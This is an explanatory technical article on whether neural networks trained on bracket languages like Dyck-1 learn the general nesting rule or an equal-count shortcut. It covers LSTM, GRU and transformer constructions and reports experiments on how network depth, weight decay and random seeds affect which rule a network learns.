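# When training data fit both a general algorithm and a shortcut: evidence from bracket and counting languages

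## What does it mean for two algorithms to fit the same training data?

A neural network learns from a finite set of examples, and people then use it on inputs outside that set. Many rules can give the right answer on every training example but disagree on other inputs, so the examples alone do not determine which rule the network learns. Bracket languages are convenient for studying this problem because a line or two of mathematics can define both the rule a designer wants and a shortcut the network might learn instead. Anyone can then list the strings on which the two differ.

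The *intended* solution is the rule the designer wants the network to follow on every input. A *proxy* solution is a different rule that scores just as well on the training data.

A *general algorithm* gives the intended answer on every input, while a *shortcut* gives it on inputs from the training distribution but fails on some others. The training distribution is the source of the training examples, usually a random generator. Inputs from that source are *in-distribution*, and inputs from a different source are *out-of-distribution*.

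### Languages of brackets and counts

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of them, and a formal language is any set of strings, finite or infinite. A recogniser is a device that takes in a string and either accepts or rejects it. It recognises a language if it accepts exactly the strings in that language.

Dyck-1 is the language of correctly nested brackets of one type. The *depth* at any point in a string is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. A string belongs to Dyck-1 if its depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built network constructions, gives `()(())` as a member and `())(()` as a non-member. The second string has three opening and three closing brackets, but its depth falls to −1 at the third symbol.

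Dyck-k is the same language with k types of bracket. In `([)]` each type balances on its own, but the string is not in Dyck-2, because the square bracket opened last and should have closed first. A recogniser that only counts each type separately cannot detect this error. With two or more types, it has to remember the order of the open brackets, using the kind of memory computer scientists call a stack. Dyck languages matter beyond brackets because, by a theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger, every context-free language (the class that covers most programming-language syntax) can be built from a Dyck language and a much simpler finite-state one.

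Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, defined a depth-bounded version, Dyck-(k,m), as the strings of Dyck-k whose depth never exceeds m. They did this partly because clauses in human languages rarely nest more than three deep in the middle of one another, and partly because a network's memory is finite. A network with d internal units of p bits each has at most 2^(dp) configurations, so it cannot keep track of unlimited depth. When depth is limited, the network only has to distinguish a finite number of situations. For one bracket type and a limit of 5, there are seven: the depths 0 to 5, plus "already wrong".

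A *counter language* is one that a machine can recognise by keeping one or more counts. Merrill (2020), in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, describes the machine as a finite set of states with integer counters. It takes one step per symbol, and the symbol, the current state and which counters are at zero determine the next state and the change to each counter. The standard example is aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. On *aabb* the counter runs 1, 2, 1, 0 and the machine accepts. On *aaba* it runs 1, 2, 1, and then the final *a*, which follows a *b*, sends the machine into a state from which it can never accept. Dyck-1 is also a counter language, but Dyck-2 is not.

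### Two tasks

Researchers train networks on these languages in two main ways. In the first, the network takes in a whole string and outputs accept or reject, so the training set needs both members and non-members of the language.

In the second, the network reads a string from the language one symbol at a time and predicts what may come next. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) use the full set of permitted next brackets as the target. For `(())`, the right answer is "either bracket" after each of the first three symbols and "opening bracket only" after the fourth. Their network counts as accepting a string if it gets every prediction right. Language modelling is similar, but the network learns a probability for each possible next symbol from the symbol that actually came next.

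The choice of task affects how much the data reveal. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, point out that a set of permitted next symbols carries information about strings outside the training set. In Dyck-1, the target "opening bracket only" at depth zero implies that every string continuing with a closing bracket is invalid. An accept-or-reject label gives one bit for the whole string and does not show where an invalid string breaks the rules.

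### Networks and training

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simplest version, the new state is h_t = tanh(W·h_(t−1) + U·x_t + b), where x_t encodes the current symbol, W, U and b are the network's weights, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1.

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with a second store, called the cell, and gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1. At each step, the network multiplies the old cell value by one gate and a new contribution by another, then adds the results to get the new cell value. If both gates stay at 1, the cell adds up the contributions, so it would count bracket depth if each opening bracket contributed +1 and each closing bracket −1.

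A transformer processes all positions of a string in parallel. It holds a vector of numbers for each position and revises these vectors through a series of layers. Information moves between positions through *attention*, which gives each position a weighted average of the contents of the positions it can draw on. The weights are positive and sum to one. Equal weights give a plain average, such as the fraction of brackets so far that are opening brackets. If nearly all the weight is on one position, attention effectively looks up a single symbol. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared theories that allow only one of these uses and concluded from experiments that trained transformers can do both. Because an average ignores order, most transformers also use a positional encoding, which marks each symbol's position.

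Gradient training works the same way for all three. The weights start at random values. A loss function measures how bad the outputs are. In the accept-or-reject task, a network that gives probability p to "in the language" has a loss of −log p if the string is in the language and −log(1−p) if it is not. The training program calculates how the loss would change with each weight, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the initial weights or the order of the data. *Weight decay* is an optional setting that steadily shrinks the weights during training.

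The loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training strings. Two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on those strings have the same loss, even if their outputs differ on other strings.

### Nested and Equal-Count

Write d(j) for the depth after the first j symbols of a string of length n. In substance, these are the two rules that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, set against each other:

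- **Equal-Count** accepts the string exactly when d(n) = 0.
- **Nested** accepts the string exactly when d(n) = 0 and d(j) ≥ 0 for every j from 1 to n.

Nested is Dyck-1. Equal-Count drops the condition on the way there and keeps only the one at the end. Three strings of length four cover all the cases:

| String | Depth after each symbol | Equal-Count | Nested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `()()` | 1, 0, 1, 0 | accept | accept |
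| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | accept | reject |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | reject | reject |

Every string that satisfies Nested also satisfies Equal-Count, so there is no fourth case. Equal-Count's only mistake as a substitute for Nested is to accept strings that it should reject.

Equal-Count is simpler than Nested because it depends only on two totals, so shuffling the string would not change its answer. Nested has to track the running depth and whether that depth has ever gone negative. Equal-Count is still an exact algorithm for a different language, and it works for that language at any length.

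A string like `())(` is a *disambiguating example*, an input on which two rules that fit the rest of the data give different answers. One such string labeled "reject" logically rules out Equal-Count, but only experiments can show whether it stops a network from learning something close to Equal-Count.

### How often the rules disagree

Many strings distinguish the two rules. Of the 2⁶ = 64 bracket strings of length six, 20 have equal counts, because there are 20 ways to choose which three positions hold opening brackets. Only five of those 20 are nested: `((()))`, `(()())`, `(())()`, `()(())` and `()()()`. The rules disagree on the other 15.

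The disagreements are the strings with equal counts whose depth goes negative somewhere, and we can count them for any number of pairs, n. Flipping every bracket after the first point where the depth goes negative produces a string with n−1 opening brackets and n+1 closing ones. This step is reversible, because any string with that make-up must also go negative, and flipping everything after the first such point recovers the original. The number of disagreements therefore equals the number of ways to place n−1 opening brackets in 2n positions, which is 15 for n = 3 and 167,960 for n = 10.

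| Length | All strings | Equal-Count | Nested | Disagree | Share of all strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 6 | 64 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 23% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 252 | 42 | 210 | 21% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 184,756 | 16,796 | 167,960 | 16% |

Both rules reject every string of odd length. At even lengths, the share of strings on which they disagree falls slowly and is still about 12% at length 40. As length grows, the rules soon disagree on most strings with equal counts, because only one in n+1 such strings of length 2n is nested. At length 20, that is one in eleven.

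A small sample of uniformly random strings is therefore almost always enough to separate the two rules. Among 100 random strings of length 20, the expected number on which the rules disagree is 16, and the chance of getting none is about one in 38 million. If the training data fit both rules, something must have excluded those strings.

That can happen by design or by accident. Random strings make a poor training set for Dyck-1 because fewer than 2% of them at length 20 are members, so people usually generate members and non-members separately. Butoi and colleagues warn that random non-members often look so unlike members that telling them apart is too easy. They make half of their candidate non-members by applying a few random edits to a member, with smaller numbers of edits more likely.

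Applied to Dyck-1, a single edit never produces a disambiguating example. Inserting or deleting one bracket shifts the balance by one, and replacing a bracket with its opposite shifts it by two. Either way the counts come out unequal and both rules reject the string. A training set whose non-members were all one edit away from correct would look demanding and would leave Equal-Count with a perfect score. (The other half of Butoi and colleagues' candidates are uniformly random, so their recipe as a whole would not have this gap.)

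### Ambiguity by content and ambiguity by range

Data can leave the choice between rules open in two ways.

The first is *ambiguity by content*, in which the training data lack the strings on which the rules differ, even though those strings are not longer or more deeply nested than the ones included. Nested and Equal-Count are the standard case. Li and colleagues created this ambiguity on purpose by excluding every string that satisfies only Equal-Count from training. They also studied a parallel in English. A learner could turn "The bird will leave" into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and the result would be the same. The two rules give different results for "The bird that can sing will leave", where the first rule produces "Can the bird that sing will leave?" Both rules fit training data that contain no sentences of that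 kind.

The second is *ambiguity by range*, where the training strings are all short, or all shallow, and the rules differ only beyond them. A recogniser that follows Nested, except that its counter cannot rise above 20, is right on every string of up to 40 symbols. It first goes wrong at length 41, where it accepts 21 opening brackets followed by 20 closing ones. A lookup table that accepted only the 23,714 nested strings of length 20 or less, counting the empty one, would also fit any data in that range. Butoi and colleagues observe that a finite training set is always consistent with infinitely many rules for longer strings. They use the term *inductive bias* for the way an architecture leads to one of them.

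*Length generalisation* is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training. Length and depth can vary separately, since a very long string may never nest deeper than one level. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) trains on strings of at most 40 symbols and tests on strings of up to 2,560, but its language is Dyck-(30,5), which limits nesting to five levels. Suzgun and colleagues trained on Dyck-1 strings of 2 to 50 symbols and tested on strings of 52 to 100, with no limit on depth, so their test strings could be deeper as well as longer.

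The two ambiguities need different remedies. The designer can rule out Equal-Count by adding a short string that it gets wrong. Longer strings help against rivals that differ only beyond the training range, but only up to the length of those strings, and a counter that sticks a little higher fits the new data as well as the earlier counter fit the old data. Training on next-symbol targets also rules out Equal-Count, even when every training string is nested, because Equal-Count would allow a closing bracket at any time and the targets exclude one at depth zero. These targets do not rule out a counter that sticks above the training depth.

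### Why a held-out test set does not help

Researchers usually check a trained network by measuring its accuracy on data held out from training. This guards against memorising individual examples but not against either kind of ambiguity, because the held-out strings come from the same source as the training strings.

If a source produces disambiguating examples with probability ε, the in-distribution accuracies of the two rules differ by at most ε. When ε is zero, the accuracies are identical, and no test set from that source can separate the rules, however large it is. When ε is small, the difference is still hard to detect. If one example in 10,000 is disambiguating, a test set of 1,000 strings contains none about 90% of the time, and when it does contain one, the wrong rule's accuracy typically drops by only a tenth of a percentage point.

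The same thing happens in practice when the training data cover a limited range of lengths. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers could learn Dyck-1 with a depth limit of four at every length they tried, from 8 to 256, when the training and test strings had the same length. When they trained on lengths of 8 to 32 and tested on lengths up to 256, the models had limited success, even with a search over 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding. The in-distribution scores would not have revealed this problem.

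To find out which rule a network follows, one has to test it on strings where the rules differ. For the bracket rules, the *Nested score* is the percentage of strings that are Equal-Count but not Nested that the network rejects. A network that follows Nested scores 100%, and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0%. The score doesn't show whether the network still follows the rule on strings longer than those tested. The recogniser whose counter sticks at 20, for example, scores 100% on test strings of up to 40 brackets. Testing on longer strings doesn't distinguish the two rules if the source also leaves out strings that are Equal-Count but not Nested, since a network that follows Equal-Count would pass that test at any length.

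## What algorithms can recurrent networks and transformers use to check brackets?

A network can only learn an algorithm that its architecture can carry out. Recurrent networks and transformers can both follow Nested, but they use different mechanisms. In both architectures, the mechanism for Equal-Count is the mechanism for Nested with a part missing.

### Counting in a single LSTM cell

Written out, the update of an LSTM cell's value c is

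c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

Here f_t and i_t are the two gates, and the new contribution g_t lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all three from the current symbol and its previous output. Its output at each step is h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t), where o_t is a third gate that can stay at 1.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, give the settings that turn the cell into a counter:

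- To count, set f and i to 1, and set g to +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one.
- To hold the count, set f to 1 and i to 0.
- To reset the count to zero, set f and i to 0.

Large weights push all these values close to the ends of their ranges and keep them there, so training doesn't have to find a precise intermediate value. But the values never quite reach the ends. Weiss and colleagues mention a cell that adds 0.99 and subtracts 0.98. Its error grows by 0.01 with every pair of brackets and reaches a whole bracket after 100 pairs. This kind of error is why trained LSTMs count correctly only up to some length.

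A cell that only counts implements Equal-Count. On `())(` it runs 1, 0, −1, 0 and ends at 0, as it does on `()()`. To implement Nested, the network must also record that the depth went negative, which it can do with the "hold" setting. Suppose the input gate i depends on the previous output h, with a weight of 40 and a bias of 10. While the count is zero or more, h is zero or more, and the gate stays open. When the count reaches −1, h falls to tanh(−1) ≈ −0.76, the gate's input falls to about −20, and the gate shuts. The cell then runs 1, 0, −1, −1 and stays at −1 however the string continues. The recogniser also needs a final readout that accepts only values near zero.

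In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023) studied the simplest recurrent network, a single linear cell with no gates. At each step, the cell multiplies its old value by U and adds a for an opening bracket or b for a closing one. They proved that it implements Equal-Count if and only if U = 1 and a = −b. If U were 0.99, a bracket read 100 steps ago would carry 37% of its original weight. No values of U, a and b implement Nested, because a linear cell cannot treat negative counts differently from positive ones.

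The next-symbol task requires less of the cell. To predict which brackets may come next in a nested string, the network only has to check whether the count is above zero. If a closing bracket arrives at depth zero, it contradicts the network's last prediction and the scoring procedure rejects the string, so the network doesn't have to remember the error. In one of the best-known results on the subject, Suzgun and colleagues trained an LSTM with a single hidden unit on next symbols and found that it learns Dyck-1, but they tested it only on valid strings. Their result is good evidence that the cell learns to count up and down, though it doesn't show whether the cell would also have learned to freeze after an error.

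### Why GRUs count less well

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simplified relative of the LSTM. According to the textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), people often treat it as an equivalent that costs less to compute. For counting, the two are not equivalent. The GRU has no separate cell, and its state changes by

h_t = z_t · h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t) · g_t

where z_t is between 0 and 1 and g_t between −1 and 1. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and g_t, so it can never leave the range from −1 to 1. Preserving the old count in full would require z = 1, and then nothing new could enter. The LSTM avoids this conflict because it has two independent gates.

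A GRU can still count by storing the count as a fraction, for example by halving its state at every opening bracket, so that ten brackets take it from 1 to 1/1024. No gate setting doubles the state again, so closing brackets would need a second counter. The gates would also have to hold precise values in the middle of their range, which Weiss and colleagues argue are much harder to find and maintain. At finite precision, the fractions eventually become too small to tell apart. The simple tanh network has a similar problem. Replacing tanh with ReLU, the function max(0, x), removes the upper limit on the state and allows counting with two units, one for increments and one for decrements, but such networks are known to be hard to train.

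Experiments support this analysis. Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units on aⁿbⁿ for n up to 100. In the LSTM, individual cell values visibly acted as counters. The GRU showed no clear count, and above n = 38 it accepted strings with one b too many. In the Dyck-1 experiments of Suzgun and colleagues, the median GRU was right on 100% of new strings of up to 50 symbols but only 84% of strings of 52 to 100 symbols. The median LSTM was still right on 100% of the longer strings. A GRU can therefore fit short strings with a counter that works only over a limited range.

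### Two bracket types need a stack

A network with one counter per bracket type wrongly accepts `([)]`, and adding more counters cannot fix this. A string can begin with n opening brackets, each round or square, in 2ⁿ ways. Each beginning needs a different sequence of closing brackets, so a recogniser must end up in a different configuration after each one. Two counters distinguish only n + 1 of these beginnings, or 11 out of 1,024 when n = 10. With k counters, the number of configurations grows roughly as nᵏ, which 2ⁿ eventually exceeds for any fixed k.

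A stack records the order of the open brackets. The recogniser puts each opening bracket on top of the stack, and at each closing bracket it checks that the top one has the same type and removes it. It rejects `([)]` because `[` is on top of the stack when it reaches `)`.

In principle, a recurrent network can store a stack as the digits of a single number. In one classic construction, the network puts a zero on the stack by dividing the number by four and adding a quarter. Weiss and colleagues calculate that 32-bit arithmetic allows only about 15 such steps, and they doubt that gradient training would find such a delicate arrangement.

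Suzgun and colleagues compared counting with stack use. They drew training strings from one Dyck-2 generator and gave them two different sets of next-symbol targets. Both sets always permit opening brackets, but after `([` the Dyck-2 targets permit only `]` as a closing bracket, while the per-type targets permit either `]` or `)`. LSTMs with four hidden units learned the per-type targets almost perfectly. On the Dyck-2 targets, the best of ten runs got 48% of new strings of similar length right. The experiment shows that per-type counting is much easier for these tiny networks to learn, but it doesn't show that larger LSTMs would fail on the Dyck-2 targets.

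The same researchers also trained an LSTM to predict only the last closing bracket of a Dyck-2 string, and it scored 100%. That task doesn't need a stack, because the missing bracket belongs to whichever type has one more opening bracket than closing brackets. Counting each type separately therefore always gives the right answer. The cell values suggested to the researchers that the network was counting in some complicated way.

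### How a transformer totals brackets

A transformer has no memory that it can add to at each symbol, but it can compute an average. If the weights that compute attention scores are all zero, every score is the same, so each position attends equally to all the positions available to it. Many transformers use a causal mask, which limits each position to itself and earlier ones, so equal attention at position i gives the average over the first i symbols.

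If opening brackets are coded as 1 and closing brackets as 0, this average is p, the share of opening brackets so far. If they are coded as +1 and −1 instead, the average is the depth divided by i, which equals 2p − 1. Because i is positive, this second average has the same sign as the depth and is zero exactly when the depth is zero. One layer of attention is therefore enough to check Equal-Count at the last position.

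*The Transformer Cookbook* gives a two-layer construction for Nested. After the first layer's attention, a feed-forward step, which acts on each position separately, computes ReLU(−depth/i). The result is positive where the depth is negative and zero everywhere else. The second layer averages these error signals over all positions so far. The string is in Dyck-1 if, at the last position, the average from layer 1 and the average error are both zero. On `())(` the numbers are:

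| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Layer 1: depth divided by position | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Layer 1: error signal | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Layer 2: average error so far | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/12 |

The final average from layer 1 is 0, so Equal-Count would accept. The average error is 1/12, so Nested rejects.

The construction is exact, but the error signal can be very small. A single violation near the end of a string of length n produces an average error of about 1/n², or one part in a million at length 1,000. A network that treats values below a fixed threshold as zero would miss it beyond some length. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) removes such scaling factors with layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the vector at each position, and its construction works at any length.

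### Why one layer struggles

Attention in the first layer uses only the raw symbols. The layer computes the depth at every position in parallel, so it can't use the depth from one position when computing another. A second attention layer is needed to pass information such as "the depth was negative at position 3" to the end of the string.

A one-layer transformer with a causal mask and no positional encodings also can't detect most differences in symbol order. At the last position, it computes a weighted average in which each symbol's weight and content depend only on which symbol it is, so shuffling the earlier symbols doesn't change the output. It must therefore give the same answer for `()()` and `)(()`, which have the same counts and the same last symbol, although only `()()` is correctly nested. It can still reject `())(` because that string ends in an opening bracket.

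*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves a general version of this limit for transformers that round their numbers to fixed precision except inside attention. The paper also tests the limit by training transformers on strings made of alternating blocks of a's and b's, where only order matters. On strings with four blocks, one-layer networks scored 22% and two-layer networks scored 100%, as the theory predicted.

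Positional encodings let attention distinguish between copies of the same symbol at different positions, which weakens the argument from shuffling. Even so, *The Transformer Cookbook* cites a proof that a one-layer transformer can recognise Dyck languages only if its size grows at least in proportion to the length of the strings. A large enough single layer may still work for short strings.

### The algorithm as a C-RASP program

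C-RASP is a small programming language that Yang and Chiang designed so that every program compiles into a transformer. A program computes true-or-false values and whole numbers at each position i. Its only way of moving information between positions is to count how many positions up to i have some property. Their program for Dyck-1, with the variables renamed, is:

```
open(i)      = number of "(" up to position i
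close(i)     = number of ")" up to position i
violation(i) = close(i) > open(i)
errors(i)    = number of positions j up to i where violation(j) is true
matched(i)   = errors(i) is 0
balanced(i)  = open(i) equals close(i)
accept(i)    = matched(i) and balanced(i)
```

The value of `accept` at the last position is the answer. The `errors` line counts the positions where a comparison between two other counts is true, so the program nests one count inside another. Yang and Chiang proved that a transformer needs no more layers than the depth of this nesting, which is two here.

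Equal-Count needs only the variables `open`, `close` and `balanced`, and it fits in one layer. The number of variables also gives a rough estimate of the width needed. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), two numbers per variable at each position, plus a constant, are enough to run a C-RASP program. That comes to about 14 numbers for Nested and 6 for Equal-Count. These widths are for hand-built networks and don't show what training will find.

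C-RASP probably can't express Dyck-2, though Yang and Chiang did not prove this. Altabaa and colleagues point out that C-RASP's counting corresponds to attention with fixed, even weights, whereas a trained transformer's weights can depend on the content of the positions.

### Matching brackets pair by pair

Content-dependent attention allows a different algorithm, which cancels matching brackets from the inside out. *The Transformer Cookbook* describes it for strings whose depth never exceeds a limit D. Every position carries a bit that is 1 while its bracket is unmatched. In the first round, the network compares each bracket with its immediate neighbours. If an opening bracket comes directly before a closing bracket of the same type, the network sets both bits to 0. In later rounds, it finds the nearest unmatched bracket on each side of every position and repeats the check. After D rounds,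 the network accepts the string if every bracket is matched.

On `(())(()())`, the first round cancels three inner pairs and leaves `()()`, and the second round cancels the rest. On `([)]`, no opening bracket is next to a closing bracket of its own type, so nothing cancels and the network rejects the string. The method therefore handles several bracket types without an explicit stack. It relies on positional encodings and attention that puts all its weight on one position.

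Pair matching needs one round for each level of nesting, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A network with two rounds correctly checks strings up to depth 2, but it wrongly rejects `((()))`. If the training strings are all this shallow, pair matching and counting with no depth limit both fit them perfectly.

### What one trained classifier had learned

These constructions show what a network could do. One group of interpretability researchers reverse-engineered a trained transformer that checked brackets. It had three layers, two attention heads (separate attention computations) per layer, and no causal mask. They trained it on 100,000 labeled strings of up to 40 brackets, and it classified 99.99% of random strings correctly.

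The algorithm they found resembles the two-layer construction run from right to left, probably because the model's answer is read from a marker at the start of the string. A head in the first layer computes roughly the share of opening brackets from each position to the end. At the first position this covers the whole string, and two later heads check Equal-Count by testing whether the share is exactly one half. The same two heads also test whether the string begins with an opening bracket, which we can call *First-Symbol*. Feed-forward steps test at each position whether the share from there to the end exceeds one half. If it does in a string with equal counts, the depth before that position was negative. Another head in the last layer gathers any failures.

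The first head puts some attention on symbols before the position in question, so its averages are not exact. This does not affect the check when the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. In that case, if more than half of the brackets after some point are opening ones, fewer than half of those before it are. A small amount of attention to the earlier brackets therefore moves the average closer to one half but not across it.

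First-Symbol is redundant in a correct algorithm, since a string that begins with a closing bracket already has negative depth. Adding it to Equal-Count takes little extra computation and, at length 20, rejects 92,378 (55%) of the 167,960 strings that Equal-Count wrongly accepts. Also checking that the last symbol is a closing bracket raises this to 81%.

The researchers tested their account by swapping internal values between inputs that the account treats as equivalent. They scored the results on a scale where 100% is the performance of the intact network and 0% is that of a network with shuffled outputs. An account with Equal-Count and the negative-depth test scored 88%, and adding First-Symbol raised this to 93%. Their most detailed version scored 72%, which was worse in absolute terms than giving every string the same probability. The evidence therefore supports the broad outline better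 than the details. The outline also applies only to random strings, and the network struggled on strings chosen to be difficult.

### Shortcuts and the strings that expose them

A network can also use length or position as a shortcut. Suzgun and colleagues found LSTM units that counted the length of the string, and a positional encoding gives a transformer each symbol's position directly. If every non-member in the training data were made by adding one bracket to a nested string or deleting one from it, all would have odd length, and a network could classify the data perfectly by checking whether the length is even. If the members were all flat, like `()()()`, it could check that opening brackets are at odd positions and closing brackets at even ones.

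Each shortcut below fits some training set and fails on a short string, except the length limit, which fails only beyond the training range.

| Shortcut | Accepts when | Example of an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal-Count | the totals of opening and closing brackets are equal | accepts `)(` |
| First-Symbol | the string begins with an opening bracket | accepts `((` |
| Equal-Count with First-Symbol | both of these tests pass | accepts `())(` |
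| Equal-Count with first and last symbols | the totals are equal, the first bracket is opening and the last is closing | accepts `())(()` |
| Counts per type, for Dyck-2 | each type is nested when taken alone | accepts `([)]` |
| Pair matching with two rounds | no bracket is left after two rounds | rejects `((()))` |
| Even length | the number of symbols is even | accepts `((` |
| Length limit | the string is nested and has at most 40 symbols | rejects `()` repeated 21 times |
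| Alternating positions | odd positions hold opening brackets and even positions closing ones, and the length is even | rejects `(())` |

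## Which rule does a network learn when the data leave the choice open?

A transformer with two or more layers can implement Nested, Equal-Count or a mixture of partial checks. When all of these fit the training data, only an experiment can show which one training tends to produce. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers on bracket strings that fit both Nested and Equal-Count, then tested each one on strings where the two rules disagree.

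### The training strings

The training set contains 200,000 distinct strings. Half satisfy both rules and are labeled "accept", and half satisfy neither and are labeled "reject". To make each string, the researchers drew an even length between 2 and 40, with lengths near 20 the most common. For an "accept" example, they drew a nested string of that length, with every such string equally likely. For a "reject" example, they chose each bracket at random and discarded the string if its counts were equal. The training set has no strings that are Equal-Count but not Nested, and the researchers used 1,000 such strings to measure each network's Nested score.

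The strings all had even length, so a network could not use parity as a shortcut. Both rules reject every string of odd length, so if odd lengths had been as common as even ones, a network could have identified about half of the "reject" examples by length alone. The paper's main text describes the length as a binomial draw with 40 trials, which would include odd numbers, but the detailed recipe in its appendix produces only even ones. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), which reports on new networks trained on the same data, also describes the lengths as always even.

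Length is a weaker hint about a string's label. Only 2,055 nested strings have 16 symbols or fewer, and the researchers discarded duplicates. The recipe for "reject" examples should produce about 15,000 strings in that range, so a short training string is far more likely to be a "reject". A network can't reach perfect accuracy from length alone, and this hint favours neither rule.

Many of the "reject" examples also have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. At length 20, about 39% of the "reject" examples have eleven brackets of one kind and nine of the other, the smallest imbalance an even length allows. A network must compare the totals fairly precisely to classify these correctly.

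### What the 270 networks learned

Li and colleagues used transformers with a causal mask and 64 numbers per position, and read the answer from a marker at the end of the string. They varied three settings:

- depth: 1, 2 or 3 layers
- attention heads per layer: 2 or 4
- weight decay: 0, 0.001 or 0.01

They trained 15 networks for each of the 18 combinations, using five seeds for the initial weights and three for the order of the data. Each run went through the training set five times, for a total of one million examples.

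All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings from the training distribution. Their Nested scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

| Layers | Networks | Nested score of 0% | First-Symbol on withheld strings | Nested score of 90% or more | All others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 72 |
| Total | 270 | 66 | 18 | 28 | 158 |

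Sixty-six networks followed Equal-Count exactly and accepted every withheld string. Twenty-eight had a Nested score of at least 90%, but only three of these rejected every withheld string.

### Depth

The overall totals overstate how common Equal-Count was among networks able to learn either rule. Of the 66 networks that followed it exactly, 61 had only one layer. One-layer networks probably could not implement Nested, even though the data were compatible with it. None of them learned it, which fits the theoretical limits on using the depth at one position to compute something at another. Among the 180 networks with more than one layer, only five (3%) followed Equal-Count exactly, while 28 (16%) had a Nested score of at least 90%.

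Two-layer networks leaned clearly towards Nested, and only 2% of them scored below 20%. Three-layer networks varied widely. The largest cluster was 20 networks that scored below 10%, but 13 scored at least 90%. A third layer can pass its input on almost unchanged, so adding one doesn't remove any ability. The difference between two and three layers must therefore come from which solution training finds.

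Li and colleagues describe this pattern as an inverted U, with the preference for Nested highest at the middle depth. That fits their networks, but it is weak evidence for a general law about depth, because they tried only three depths and the low score for single-layer networks probably reflects the limits of what one layer can compute.

They also conclude that networks fall into categories according to the rule they follow, rather than along a continuum. The evidence is strong for one-layer networks, which all followed Equal-Count or First-Symbol at least approximately. It is weaker for deeper networks. About 73 of the 90 two-layer networks scored between 20% and 90%, so they followed neither rule exactly.

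A network that scores just short of 100% may still have learned a rule very close to Nested. Some withheld strings, such as `())(`, have negative depth at only one position. By the Chung–Feller theorem, these make up exactly one in ten of the withheld strings of length 20, so a network that missed only these would score 90% at that length. Wang and Murfet treated three of the original networks with scores of about 91% as having learned Nested, which seems reasonable. Middling scores are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues suggest that some transformers respond to the withheld strings partly based on their resemblance to particular training examples.

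### Weight decay and the number of heads

Weight decay moved one-layer and three-layer networks towards Equal-Count, the simpler rule, as one might expect, but it moved two-layer networks towards Nested. The difference between training with and without weight decay was statistically significant at all three depths.

Weight decay generally made the networks' behaviour on withheld strings more consistent, especially in the smaller networks. All 60 one-layer networks with weight decay learned Equal-Count, compared with 12 of the 30 without it. Among two-layer networks, all 30 with the strongest weight decay had Nested scores above 50%. However, weight decay does not reliably produce the general algorithm, because the same setting helps two-layer networks learn it but hinders three-layer networks. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the simplest rule depends on the network.

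The number of attention heads had no significant effect at any depth. Networks with two heads had as many weights as networks with four, because the implementation divides the same 64 numbers per position among the heads. The comparison therefore doesn't show what would happen if the network had more numbers per position, although the paper calls it a test of width.

### Chance

Networks with identical settings often learned different rules. Li and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their initial weights, and then networks that differed only in the order of the training data, using three seeds in each comparison so that the ranges would be comparable. Nested scores often differed by at least ten points, and the largest gaps exceeded 90 points for both sources of randomness. Two networks with the same size, settings and training strings could therefore give opposite answers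 to almost every withheld string. Neither source of randomness clearly mattered more.

Wang and Murfet later trained 100 new networks on the original data, combining ten weight seeds with ten data orders. The Nested scores again formed two groups, with most networks following Equal-Count and some following Nested. The mean score was 31%, which describes neither group well.

Which rule a network learned also depended on chance in larger networks trained on English. In a revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues analysed 79 transformers that turned statements into questions. Each had six layers and about 19 million weights, and they differed essentially only in their random seeds. All 79 were perfect on new sentences from the training distribution. On sentences where the two rules give different questions, one group moved the first auxiliary verb and another moved the main clause's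 auxiliary.

A few training runs can therefore be misleading about what networks tend to learn from a dataset. If three runs in ten produce the general algorithm, there is about a 17% chance that none of five independent runs will produce it. Reporting only the average score can also mislead, because an average of 30% could come from networks that all score about 30% or from a mixture of near-perfect successes and complete failures.

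### LSTMs on the same strings

Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs on this task. Every LSTM that reached 99% in-distribution accuracy had a Nested score above 60%, so none of them learned Equal-Count.

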